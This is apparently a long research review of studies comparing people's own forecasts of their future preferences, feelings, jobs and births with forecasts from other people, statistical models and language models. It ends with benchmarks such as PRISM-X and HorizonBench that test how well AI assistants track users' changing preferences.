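Measurement noise makes people appear to change when they haven't. Suppose a student's openness to new experiences stays the same for a year, but each answer about it contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two answers given a year apart has a standard deviation of √2 × 10, or about 14.1 points. The average size of that difference, ignoring its direction, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the student will appear to have changed by about 11.3 points on average.

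Noise in the ratings largely doesn't affect predicted change, because the student makes her prediction in the same session as her current rating. If she happens to rate her openness at 72 on a day when 65 would be more typical, and expects no change, she will put down 72 again, and her predicted change will correctly be zero. The same applies to remembered change, because she recalls her old rating in the same session as she gives her new one. Noise would therefore make actual change look larger than both predicted and remembered change, which is the pattern that Molouki and colleagues found.

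They also report the two-week test-retest reliability of their two personality questionnaires, which was about 0.80 for the five-question version and 0.92 for the ten-question one. If only random error lowers these figures, noise alone would produce an apparent change of about 0.51 standard deviations of people's answers on the shorter version and 0.31 on the longer one. The longer, more reliable questionnaire was the only one of the six measures that did not show the general pattern. This exception doesn't prove that noise caused the pattern in the other five, particularly because the two questionnaires also used different rating scales, but it is a reason not to take 0.72 as the size of people's error.

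The other feature is that a sensible person who doesn't know which way they will change should predict no change. Suppose the nurse rates her wish to live abroad at 60 out of 100, and knows that in three years it is equally likely to be 50 or 70. Her best single forecast is 60, which gives a squared error of 100 either way. If she predicts 70, she will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, for an average squared error of 200. A researcher who compares her predicted change of zero with her actual change of 10 points, without asking how much she expected to change, will wrongly conclude that she thought she would stay the same.

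The same reasoning may explain some of the end-of-history illusion. People looking back know which way they changed and can report the whole change, while people looking forward have to average over possible changes in opposite directions. A reasonable person could therefore remember a change of 10 points and predict none. Researchers could avoid this by asking people for a range of likely answers, or how far they expect to move in either direction, instead of one predicted answer.

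### Expecting change for the better

Random error is a less likely explanation for Molouki and colleagues' results on the direction of change, because errors upwards and downwards should roughly cancel out across many people. On average, students overestimated their future improvement by 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers counted higher ratings as improvements because a separate group of 100 people had said they would be pleased by an increase in nearly all the traits and values. When the graduating students judged for themselves which changes were improvements, the overall pattern was the same.

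In the year-long study, personality ratings fell overall for about half the students. These students had predicted an average rise of 3.62 points on the 100-point scale, but their ratings fell by 12.25. The students whose ratings rose had predicted a rise of 7.73 points and gained 13.07. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically neglect the possibility of getting worse.

Some of this difference comes from grouping the students by how things turned out. On average, they expected to improve by about 5.7 points and improved by about 0.3. If every student had predicted a 5.7-point improvement, the predictions would have been 17.9 points too high for those who declined and 7.4 points too low for those who improved. The actual errors were smaller, at 15.9 and 5.3 points. The students were therefore too optimistic as a group, but their predictions did distinguish to some extent between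 those who would do better and those who would do worse, much as the forecasts did in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis.

The participants were young American college students, and the results varied considerably between measures. On one, the graduating students improved noticeably over the four months. Even so, the optimism matters for the dispute about whose preferences an AI should follow. People who expect to change only for the better will see little reason to protect their present values from their later selves. Parfit's young Russian, who foresees losing his ideals, may be unusual.

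### What people believe about personality in general

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, July 2026) compares public beliefs about how people change over a lifetime with estimates of how they actually change. The researchers asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change in the population, on average, between ages 15 and 90. The characteristics included the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), self-esteem, health and income. The researchers then estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

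The respondents rated the personality traits as more stable than almost everything else on the list. They rated extraversion the most stable of all, but its average level falls by 0.78 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90, the sixth-largest overall change among 32 characteristics in the surveys. Self-esteem, which respondents thought changed by a typical amount, rises by only 0.22 standard deviations.

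The respondents were judging the population, not themselves, so the results don't show that anyone mispredicted their own future. The ratings also reflect how much people believe personality changes relative to other characteristics. A rating of 5 out of 11 for "how much this changes" doesn't correspond to any particular number of standard deviations, so the ratings alone can't establish that people underestimated the absolute amount of change.

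Lifetime averages are also little help in predicting change over the next few years. Extraversion falls by about 0.01 standard deviations a year on average, or 0.03 over the three years of the nurse's decision. If she knew only how extraversion typically changes with age, she would be right to expect almost no change in her own.

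## People's own forecasts against predictions made from other people's data

People's errors about their future feelings and tastes would matter less if nobody else could predict those feelings and tastes any better. Instead of asking someone what they expect, a forecaster can look at how things turned out for others, either by asking one person who has already been through the experience or by training a model on the records of millions. Researchers have compared such predictions with people's own forecasts of feelings, jobs and births. These are easier to check than wants, but jobs and births also depend heavily on luck and on what other people decide.

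### Asking someone who has been there

Using another person's experience to predict one's own is called surrogation. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth, Rebecca Eyre and Timothy Wilson tested it in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). In their first experiment, 25 female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw a photo of the man and a profile he had written. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman received the information she had not yet seen, so all of them had the same information before the date.

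According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the women who relied on a stranger's report made errors half as large as those who relied on a profile. But 75% of the participants thought the profile would have helped them predict better, and 84% thought it would do so for a future date.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and expected to have their personality assessed. Half read full descriptions of three personality types, one flattering, one neutral and one unflattering. The other half learned only how another student had felt after receiving the unflattering label. All the students predicted how they would feel if they received that label, and then received it. Those who knew only the other student's reaction made errors 63% smaller than those who had read the descriptions.

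A stranger's report can include the effects of things the forecaster would not think of. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a 2006 experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson in which people won a prize and then had to do a tedious task. People who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings badly, probably because they imagined winning it and forgot about the task. Those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately. Similarly, a colleague who has lived in Canada for three years could tell the Dutch nurse about the ordinary weeks she forgets to imagine.

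The students in these experiments made all the predictions themselves, and only their information differed. The results show that a stranger's report can be more useful than a description, but not that an outsider would predict better than someone who had both the report and the description, as people usually do outside a laboratory.

To see how people combine their own forecasts with other people's data, Walsh and Ayton asked 639 people, nearly all students, to imagine learning that they had a chronic illness. Some read about kidney disease and dialysis. Others read only that ten patients with the unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average. A third group read both. All of them predicted how happy they would be after a year.

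People who saw only the patients' rating gave the highest predictions of their own happiness, but even they predicted that they would be less happy than the patients. People who read only a description of the disease gave the lowest predictions. Those with both were in between, so the description made them rely less on the patients' experience.

Walsh and Ayton treat predictions closer to 6.5 as more accurate, but no respondent developed kidney disease during the study, so their predictions couldn't be compared with their own experience. Some respondents were also given the 6.5 figure and could have scored perfectly by copying it. The study is good evidence that people discount what others tell them, but it can't show that they were wrong to.

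When predicting what they will like, people also expect a friend's reaction to be more useful than a stranger's, and a friend's advice to be more useful still. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that people overuse these rules. Sometimes a stranger's reaction was as good a guide as a friend's, and sometimes a friend's opinion of what the person would like was no better than the friend's own reaction.

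### When tastes differ

Surrogation works best when most people react alike, as they probably do to an insulting description of their personality. Gilbert argues that such agreement is common, since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. But many choices are difficult because people like different things.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017), in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, ran simulations using 14,000 people's ratings of the same 100 jokes. They hid some of a person's ratings and used other people's to predict which of two jokes that person had found funnier. Predictions based on one randomly chosen stranger's ratings were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

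Predictions made by averaging the ratings of a whole group of 250 were right more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than guessing for people with unusual tastes. Someone whose sense of humour is the opposite of most people's would do better to avoid what the group recommends.

Giving more weight to people with similar tastes, as film and music recommendation systems do, improves predictions only when there is enough shared experience to work out who is similar. Weighting by similarity beat the plain average only after a person had rated about 15 jokes. Methods that made little or no use of similarity were best for more than four fifths of people with five jokes rated, but for only a tenth with 75.

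The nurse cannot emigrate 15 times to learn which migrants' reports to trust. She could look for migrants who resemble her in age, profession or personality, and an AI with thousands of records could do this more systematically. But people who are alike in those ways may still react differently to living abroad. Unless she knows who is similar to her in the ways that matter, the average experience of many migrants is probably a safer guide than the story of one who seems like her. The average could still mislead her, though, if her tastes are unusual.

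### Jobseekers, their caseworkers and an algorithm

A fairer test would let people use everything they know about themselves, and would compare their forecasts with someone else's forecasts of the same event. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany, based on forecasts of whether each would find a job within six months.

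Four to six weeks after the jobseekers became unemployed, interviewers from an independent company asked them for their own estimate, from 0% to 100%. Their caseworkers at the employment agency had already recorded whether they expected the person to find work in that time. The economists also used a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and averages their predictions. They trained it on people in the same regions who had lost their jobs a year earlier, using official records of age, education and up to seven years of employment history.

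| Forecaster | Share predicted to find a job | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% |
| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% |

In fact, 53% found a job, so a forecast that everyone would find one would have been right 53% of the time. Even the random forest was only about 12 percentage points more accurate than that. The differences in accuracy between the three forecasters were not statistically significant. The caseworkers correctly predicted how many people would find a job, but they were often wrong about which ones.

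The jobseekers were too optimistic, and 48% of them said they were certain to find work. An adviser could correct for this, as with forecasts of feelings. When the economists counted only estimates above about 87% as predictions of success, the jobseekers' forecasts nearly reached 64.8% accuracy, their best at any cut-off. The random forest's best was 65.5%. Both figures slightly overstate accuracy because the cut-offs were chosen after seeing the results, but they suggest that much of the algorithm's small advantage came from better calibration.

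The jobseekers and the random forest made the same prediction in roughly 70% of cases. Given the accuracy figures, they were right about 70% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, the random forest was right in about 53% of cases and the jobseeker in about 47%, so an adviser would have had little reason to prefer either prediction.

Using the jobseekers' and the random forest's predictions together was better than using either alone. The random forest's predictions alone explained 8.4% of the variation in who found a job, and adding the jobseekers' predictions raised this to 13.0%. Adding the caseworkers' predictions raised it only to 14.0%. The best simple rule was to predict that someone would find a job only if both the jobseeker and the random forest predicted it, and this rule was right 66.2% of the time. However, Van den Berg and colleagues derived the rule from the same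 1,158 people and had no second group to test it on.

The jobseekers must have known something that was not in the official records. Perhaps they had an interview the following week, or had decided to accept lower pay. The random forest's predictions hardly improved even when the economists gave it more detailed records, with monthly employment histories going back up to 25 years.

This study provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict what people will want. Most of the jobseekers presumably wanted a job throughout, and whether they got one also depended on employers. Someone who received no offers and someone who turned down three would both count as not having found work. The caseworkers and the algorithm may have estimated people's opportunities well with little information about their preferences.

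### Earlier attempts to predict lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, teams used thousands of facts about American children's early lives to predict six outcomes in adolescence. The best models did only slightly better than predicting the average for everyone (Sivak, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024, *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data*). This may be because the survey had too few participants for machine learning to work well.

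National population registers cover far more people than surveys do. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a change of address, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. But registers record what happens to people, not normally what they want. A contest in the Netherlands made it possible to compare the value of register data with that of a much smaller survey in which people were asked what they wanted.

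### Predicting births in the Netherlands

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, report on a challenge in which 147 researchers used information from 2020 or earlier to try to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. The organisers kept back the outcomes for 30% of the people and used them to score the models.

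In the first phase, 41 teams submitted 69 working models based on a long-running household survey with more than 30,000 variables, on subjects such as health, values, personality and plans for children. Most people in the age group had since left the survey, so the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 of them. In the second phase, 12 teams submitted 11 models based on government registers covering about six million people. The registers recorded people's income, work, housing and relationships, and linked them to their relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but had no data on what they wanted.

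| Data used | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Survey | Best entry | 0.76 |
| Survey | Best entry without stated intentions | 0.65 |
| Survey | Stated intentions alone | 0.64 |
| Survey | Basic facts such as age and partnership | 0.25 |
| Registers | Best entry | 0.59 |
| Registers | Life-sequence transformer | 0.57 |
| Registers | Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 |
| Registers | Basic facts such as age and partnership | 0.19 |

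The best survey model's F1 of 0.76 comes from only 395 people, about 88 of whom had a child, so chance could have affected it. When the organisers divided the survey participants in 25 other ways and retrained the model each time, the original score was near the middle of the new scores.

The winning models in both phases used gradient boosting, an established method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Their designers chose about 100 variables or fewer that they thought would affect births.

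Two teams tried methods designed to find patterns in whole lives. One used an approach similar to life2vec's, training a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on about 19 million life sequences. The other fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on "books of life", written accounts of each person's circumstances and history that ran up to about three pages.

The score of 0.57 is weak evidence of the language model's own ability to predict births, because each book of life also contained a birth probability from a gradient-boosting model. The team attributed most of the score to that probability, and a version without it did worse in their own tests. They also had to shorten the books because computing time was limited.

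Both of these models were small, and the challenge took place in 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current AI can do. Liu and colleagues have since had more success with a 24-billion-parameter language model on German life histories. But they compared it with other statistical methods, not with people's own forecasts, so their result doesn't show whether a model can predict a person's life better than that person can.

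### What stated intentions add

The survey asked people whether they thought they would have more children and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. The first answer is a forecast, and the second is closer to a current preference. Sivak and colleagues combined the answers into one variable with nine categories and used it alone to predict births. This model scored 0.64, and only 38% of the 69 entries beat it.

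One of the nine categories was for people who were already pregnant or whose partner was, so part of this success came from easy predictions. For the other categories, the model could take into account how often other people had carried out similar plans. People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within one or two years. They might not have started trying yet, or might have hoped to meet a partner first.

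A version that simply predicted a birth for everyone who hoped for one within three years scored 0.62, so learning from other people's experience improved only slightly on people's stated plans. The best model improved more by combining intentions with other information. Of the births it predicted, 91% happened, compared with 76% for intentions alone, and it identified 66% of the people who had a child, compared with 55%.

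When Sivak and colleagues retrained two models without any questions about intentions, the best model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and the score of a model that had used all the available variables from 2017 to 2020 fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Dozens of other facts about a person therefore predicted about as well as that person's answers to two questions, and the best forecast needed both. Similarly, the jobseekers' forecasts had added to what a model could learn from records.

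Stated intentions may be so useful because people take account of things that a survey or register misses. A woman who says she hopes for a child next year may know that her partner has finally agreed, or that her sister has offered to help with childcare. A model can use her answer without data on either.

### Survey or registers?

The F1 scores of 0.76 for the survey and 0.59 for the registers are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common births are. Among survey participants whose outcomes were known, 22% had a child, against 15% in the registers. The difference came from people who stopped answering the survey. The organisers could include people who reported a birth in 2021 and then left, but had to exclude those who reported no birth in 2021 and then left, because their outcomes were unknown.

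Even the survey model's adjusted score of 0.63, which allows for this, is uncertain. The test included only a few hundred people, so the score could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69 and may be no better than the registers' 0.59.

The organisers also linked survey participants to their register records and tested both models on the same 395 people. The survey model's mean squared error was 0.09 and the register model's was 0.12, a difference too large to put down to chance. The survey model may have done better partly because it was trained on data from people in the same survey, who were not entirely typical of the population.

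A few good questions therefore made up for the survey's much smaller sample. The register models would have done even worse with fewer people. When the organisers trained the best one on a sample about as small as the survey's, its score fell to 0.50. But beyond about 100,000 people, adding more hardly helped.

Combining the two kinds of data also helped. Adding the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. The predictions helped only when the register model was trained on about four million people, and not when it was trained on 500,000 people using only the kinds of information that the survey also contained.

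For the nurse, the Dutch results suggest that an AI should begin with a short conversation about her plans, which is the equivalent of the survey. It could then consult the records of everyone who had emigrated from the Netherlands, the equivalent of the register, since they might reveal obstacles that she has overlooked.

### How much is chance?

Even perfect knowledge of people's wishes would not let a model predict every birth. To estimate the highest possible score, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which having a child depended only on age, having a partner, intending to have a child within three years, and chance. They took the ages, partnerships and intentions from real women in the survey.

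In the simulation, everyone who had a partner and intended to have a child started trying immediately and kept trying. Each person's level of fertility was random, and so was whether she conceived in a given month. The chance that a pregnancy ended without a birth depended on her age. People without partners had no children. People who had a partner but did not intend to have a child had one only if their contraception failed.

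Suppose a couple has a 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have a baby within three years, they must conceive in the first 27 months or so. The chance that they don't is 0.95^27, or about 25%. Even without miscarriages, about a quarter of such couples would have no baby in time, although they wanted one and tried throughout.

The researchers then fitted a model to the simulated births using only the three characteristics. Everything else in the simulation was random, so the model's errors were due to chance and its F1 score was the estimated ceiling. If contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, the ceiling for the survey was 0.94. If it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceiling was 0.86. The best real model scored 0.76, clearly below both.

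The ceiling could be too low if genetic or medical data could predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. But Sivak and colleagues think it is more likely to be too high, because real couples postpone trying, disagree or separate, and luck also affects whether people find a partner or lose a job. Predictions also became less reliable over time, with the best register model identifying a smaller share of the births late in the three years than of those early on.

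The simulation also assumes that nobody's intentions change. The gap between 0.76 and the ceiling may therefore include people who changed their minds, along with the effects of missing data, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck. The challenge can't separate these because it scored only predictions of births. A model that relied on intentions would wrongly predict a birth for a woman who hoped for a child throughout the three years but couldn't conceive, although what she wanted never changed. It would make an equally large error in the other direction for a woman who didn't want a child in 2020 but later decided to have one and did.

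Researchers could also use the same survey to test predictions of preferences, because it repeats its questions about children. They could use models to predict people's 2023 answers from the 2020 data, then compare the results with the no-change forecast. To include people's own forecasts, researchers would also have needed to ask them in 2020 how they expected to answer in 2023, because hoping for a child within three years is not the same as predicting whether one will still hope for a child then.

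## How well language models predict one person's preferences and their changes

Which of two lives someone would rather have depends mostly on that person, whereas births and jobs depend partly on luck. Researchers have asked language models to predict how thousands of real people answer questions about their preferences, usually without the special training that one team gave its model to predict Dutch births. Most of these studies concern current preferences, but they are still relevant to predicting change, because a model that cannot tell what someone wants now is unlikely to foresee how that will change.

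### Answering as a particular person

To test how well a language model predicts one person's preferences, researchers usually put information about that person, such as an interview transcript or survey answers, in the model's prompt. They then ask a new question, tell the model to answer as that person would, and compare its answer with the person's real answer. Many call a model prompted this way a digital twin.

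*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) used transcripts of two-hour interviews to simulate 1,052 Americans. The simulations reproduced participants' answers to a long-running survey of American attitudes 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, the 85% is a ratio of these two accuracies, not the share of answers that matched. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation that matched 68% of their answers would score 85%.

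Simulations based only on demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale. In a revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, they scored 74%, while those based on interviews scored 83%, those based on survey answers 82%, and those based on both 86%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from a few basic facts about a person, or from general patterns in how Americans answer.

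*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. Its participants came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They returned for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. A language model also answered the new questions for each person, with that person's *Twin-2K-500* answers in its prompt.

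Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. The correlation measures how well the predictions distinguished between people who gave different answers to the same question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
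| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 above the 0.629 that random answers score. Hundreds of answers about a person made the predictions almost no more accurate than demographics did. They raised the correlation, but only to about 0.2, which corresponds to 4% of the variation between people.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they calculated them across questions for each person. Suppose nearly everyone rates honesty highly and queuing poorly. If a model predicted those same two ratings for everyone, its predictions would correlate strongly with each person's ratings, even though they would not show how any two people differ. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the correlation across people for each question.

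### Beating the average answer

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that the correlation between a model's predictions and people's answers depends on how predictable the answers are as well as how good the model is. A low correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at predicting individuals. To separate the two factors, researchers have to ask people the same question twice.

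*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits each answer in the Twin-2K-500 data into the average for that question and the person's deviation from that average. If Dutch nurses rate living abroad at 40 out of 100 on average and one nurse rates it at 65, her deviation is 25 points. In the actual data, people answered some questions again about four weeks later. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable between the two occasions, and the rest was noise.

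The language model's predictions accounted for 5.3% of the variation in deviations, about 9% of the maximum possible. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the model's predictions between participants in the data from Peng and colleagues, the predictions became almost worthless, so the model was using some personal information. Most of the stable differences were specific to a question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. People's own earlier answers captured 58% of these differences, while the model captured about 10%.

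Across four datasets, Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with a simple forecast that each person would give the average of other people's answers. The simple forecast was more accurate every time, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This comparison favours the average somewhat, because it uses real answers to the question, which the models usually didn't have. It is still a reasonable comparison for somebody designing an AI adviser, because the adviser can also use other people's answers when they exist.

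The survey records probably contained some of the missing information. A simple regression that learned from other participants' answers to each question predicted 15.4% of the variation in deviations, about three times as much as the language model. Training the language model on people's answers did not solve the problem. In one dataset, it made the spread of predictions much more realistic but made the predictions less accurate about who would give which answer.

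The language model captured about a quarter of the stable question-specific differences on ten questions about which policies people supported, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. Political views tend to go together, so knowing someone's party and ideology helps predict their views on taxes much more than whether they would be happy in Manitoba.

The best models now available are newer than the ones in these tests and may do better. But in the data from Peng and colleagues, two newer models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, did worse than GPT-4.1 at predicting individual deviations.

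### Choosing between two lives

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked people about whole lives, whereas most survey questions are about smaller matters than where to live or what career to have. They wrote 28 short life stories, each covering a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They showed Americans two stories at a time and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. After exclusions, the analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

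OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made the same choices. Its prompt described the respondent only as an adult living in the United States. The survey results were unpublished, so the model could not have learned them in training.

| Prediction of a person's choice | Correlation | Approximate agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
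| The same person's choice, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But the respondents were choosing for themselves, not trying to predict anyone else's choice, and their answers reflected their own unusual tastes and lapses of attention. The result therefore doesn't show that the model understood individuals better than other people do.

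The researchers estimate that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the same story in a pair, and that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pair matches these averages. The more popular story then gets 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71% of the choices. A forecaster who always picks that story will be right 71% of the time without knowing anything about the person, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 0.71² + 0.29², or 59% of the time.

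GPT-5.4 did roughly what this forecaster does. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first, and neither figure is reliably different from 100%. The model could therefore predict what Americans tend to want, but it was less precise about trade-offs. Its direct answers put 44% more value on a longer life, relative to income, than people did, and the gap rose to 126% when it reasoned first.

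To predict individuals, a model has to identify the 20% who disagree with the majority. A forecaster that knew each person's true preference in every pair would be right about 85% of the time, because only the random answers would cause errors. Knowledge of the individual could therefore raise accuracy by roughly 14 percentage points, from 71% to 85%.

Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added answers about attitudes to longevity, money, risk and hardship. This changed many of the model's choices but hardly improved its predictions. With all the information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The researchers conclude that their study cannot establish whether a language model can reveal a specific individual's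 preferences.

The nurse could still find such a model useful. If she is drawn to one of two lives and most people would prefer the other, the model could prompt her to explain why, but the majority's choice would not show that she was mistaken.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient cannot say what treatment they want, doctors usually ask a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter, what the patient would choose. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about 68% of the time. Unlike the strangers in the life-stories study, surrogates know the patient and are trying to predict that patient's choice.

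*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested whether GPT-4 could use some of a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments to predict others. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, effects on health, and cost. Each patient had answered 48 questions, and in two of the four experiments GPT-4 was asked to predict 20 answers that the researchers had held back.

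The 50 patients were synthetic, however, and the researchers generated their answers from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. GPT-4's accuracy also can't be compared directly with the 68% for surrogates, because surrogates in other studies faced different questions, and anybody could predict a choice between a cheap, effective treatment and an expensive, harmful one. To show that a model predicts better than a surrogate, researchers would need to have both predict the same real patients' answers to the same questions.

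Researchers at the National University of Singapore are building a predictor that first takes people through medical scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes the predictor as learning how someone weighs priorities such as longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. The researchers also want it to capture how these priorities shift. Even very high accuracy would not settle whether the predictor should decide for the patient.

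People's choices in dilemmas seem to be a good source of information about them as individuals, but prompting a language model may be a poor way to use it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of a person's choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement in predicting that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same examples predicted 82% of the other choices correctly, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. A hospital might therefore predict a patient's preferences better with a simple model fitted to the patient's answers than with a general chatbot that has read them.

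### Returning after two years

A prediction about a patient may have to rely on answers from years ago. The same problem affects everyday assistants that store what users have told them. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about people's preferences was still useful after two years. In 2023, participants in an earlier study had described how they wanted AI to behave and rated models' replies. In 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

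The first model was a standard version of Meta's Llama. The researchers trained the second on everyone's 2023 ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a small set of learned numbers for each person, so it could adapt to their tastes. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the person in its prompt. People saw one reply from each model and chose their favourite.

| Model | Share of first choices |
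|---|---:|
| Trained on ratings, adapted to the person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard | 22.0% |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general liked. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the model trained on everyone 4.3 points above the standard model, and adapting it to the individual added only 1.5 points. The model with the description did worse than the standard model, largely because it gave shorter replies.

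These results come from a small model with 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might have learned more from each person's ratings. People also gave higher ratings to longer and more flattering replies, but choosing a flattering reply in a short conversation doesn't show that someone would want a flattering assistant for years.

People's stated wishes had changed little. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. About 47% chose to edit their statement, usually only slightly. For wishes this general, the no-change forecast is hard to improve on. But agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, so people's wishes may have changed more than they reported.

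Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using the person's demographics and descriptions of their values and preferences. It read the participant's real conversations, ranked the four models, and picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own numerical ratings, given in the same session as their rankings, identified their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. Across all participants, however, the simulated rankings closely matched how popular each model was, so GPT-4o was again much better at predicting what people liked on average than what one person liked.

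### When a preference changes

Adapting to someone is harder when their preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such changes. It is rarely clear from real conversations exactly when or why a preference changed, so the researchers used language models to invent 360 users and write six months of conversations between each user and an assistant. A typical history is about as long as a 400-page book.

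One invented user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she finds stories and images comforting. She later goes through a restaurant fire and wins a heritage award, and by November the program that tracks her preferences lists her as preferring step-by-step plans. In December, nervous about a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The model being tested must choose among five replies, including an imaginative story that fits her old preference and a three-step plan that fits the new one.

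HorizonBench has 4,245 questions, 59% of them about preferences that have changed. When a life event changes a preference, the conversation about that event never states the new preference. In some histories, later conversations express it, but in others the event is the only clue.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and the average was 26.3%. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing.

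### Why the scores are so low

Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only the questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the user's history. Of 45,006 candidates, 9.4% were kept, compared with about a third (0.8⁵) if the five models had guessed independently, so models could often work out the right reply from the options alone.

The selection removed those questions and left ones where a model without information about the user is more likely to choose a wrong reply. So a score of 52.8% doesn't mean that an assistant would misjudge its user about half the time in ordinary use. When the researchers kept questions that at least three of the five models had answered wrongly, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

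The 25 models did slightly worse on questions about changed preferences, averaging 25.1%, compared with 27.9% for unchanged ones. All 25 scored lower on the changed ones, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but most of the models' errors had some other cause.

When the models answered wrongly, they also chose the user's outdated preference more often than chance would predict. It made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. This share varied heavily with the model that had written the conversations. It was 38.2% for OpenAI's o3, 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied more than half the questions. The lower accuracy on changed preferences is the more dependable result because it appeared in all three sets.

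Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. To check whether the models were simply failing to find the relevant conversations in long histories, the researchers also gave them only those conversations. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
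|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a statement of the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

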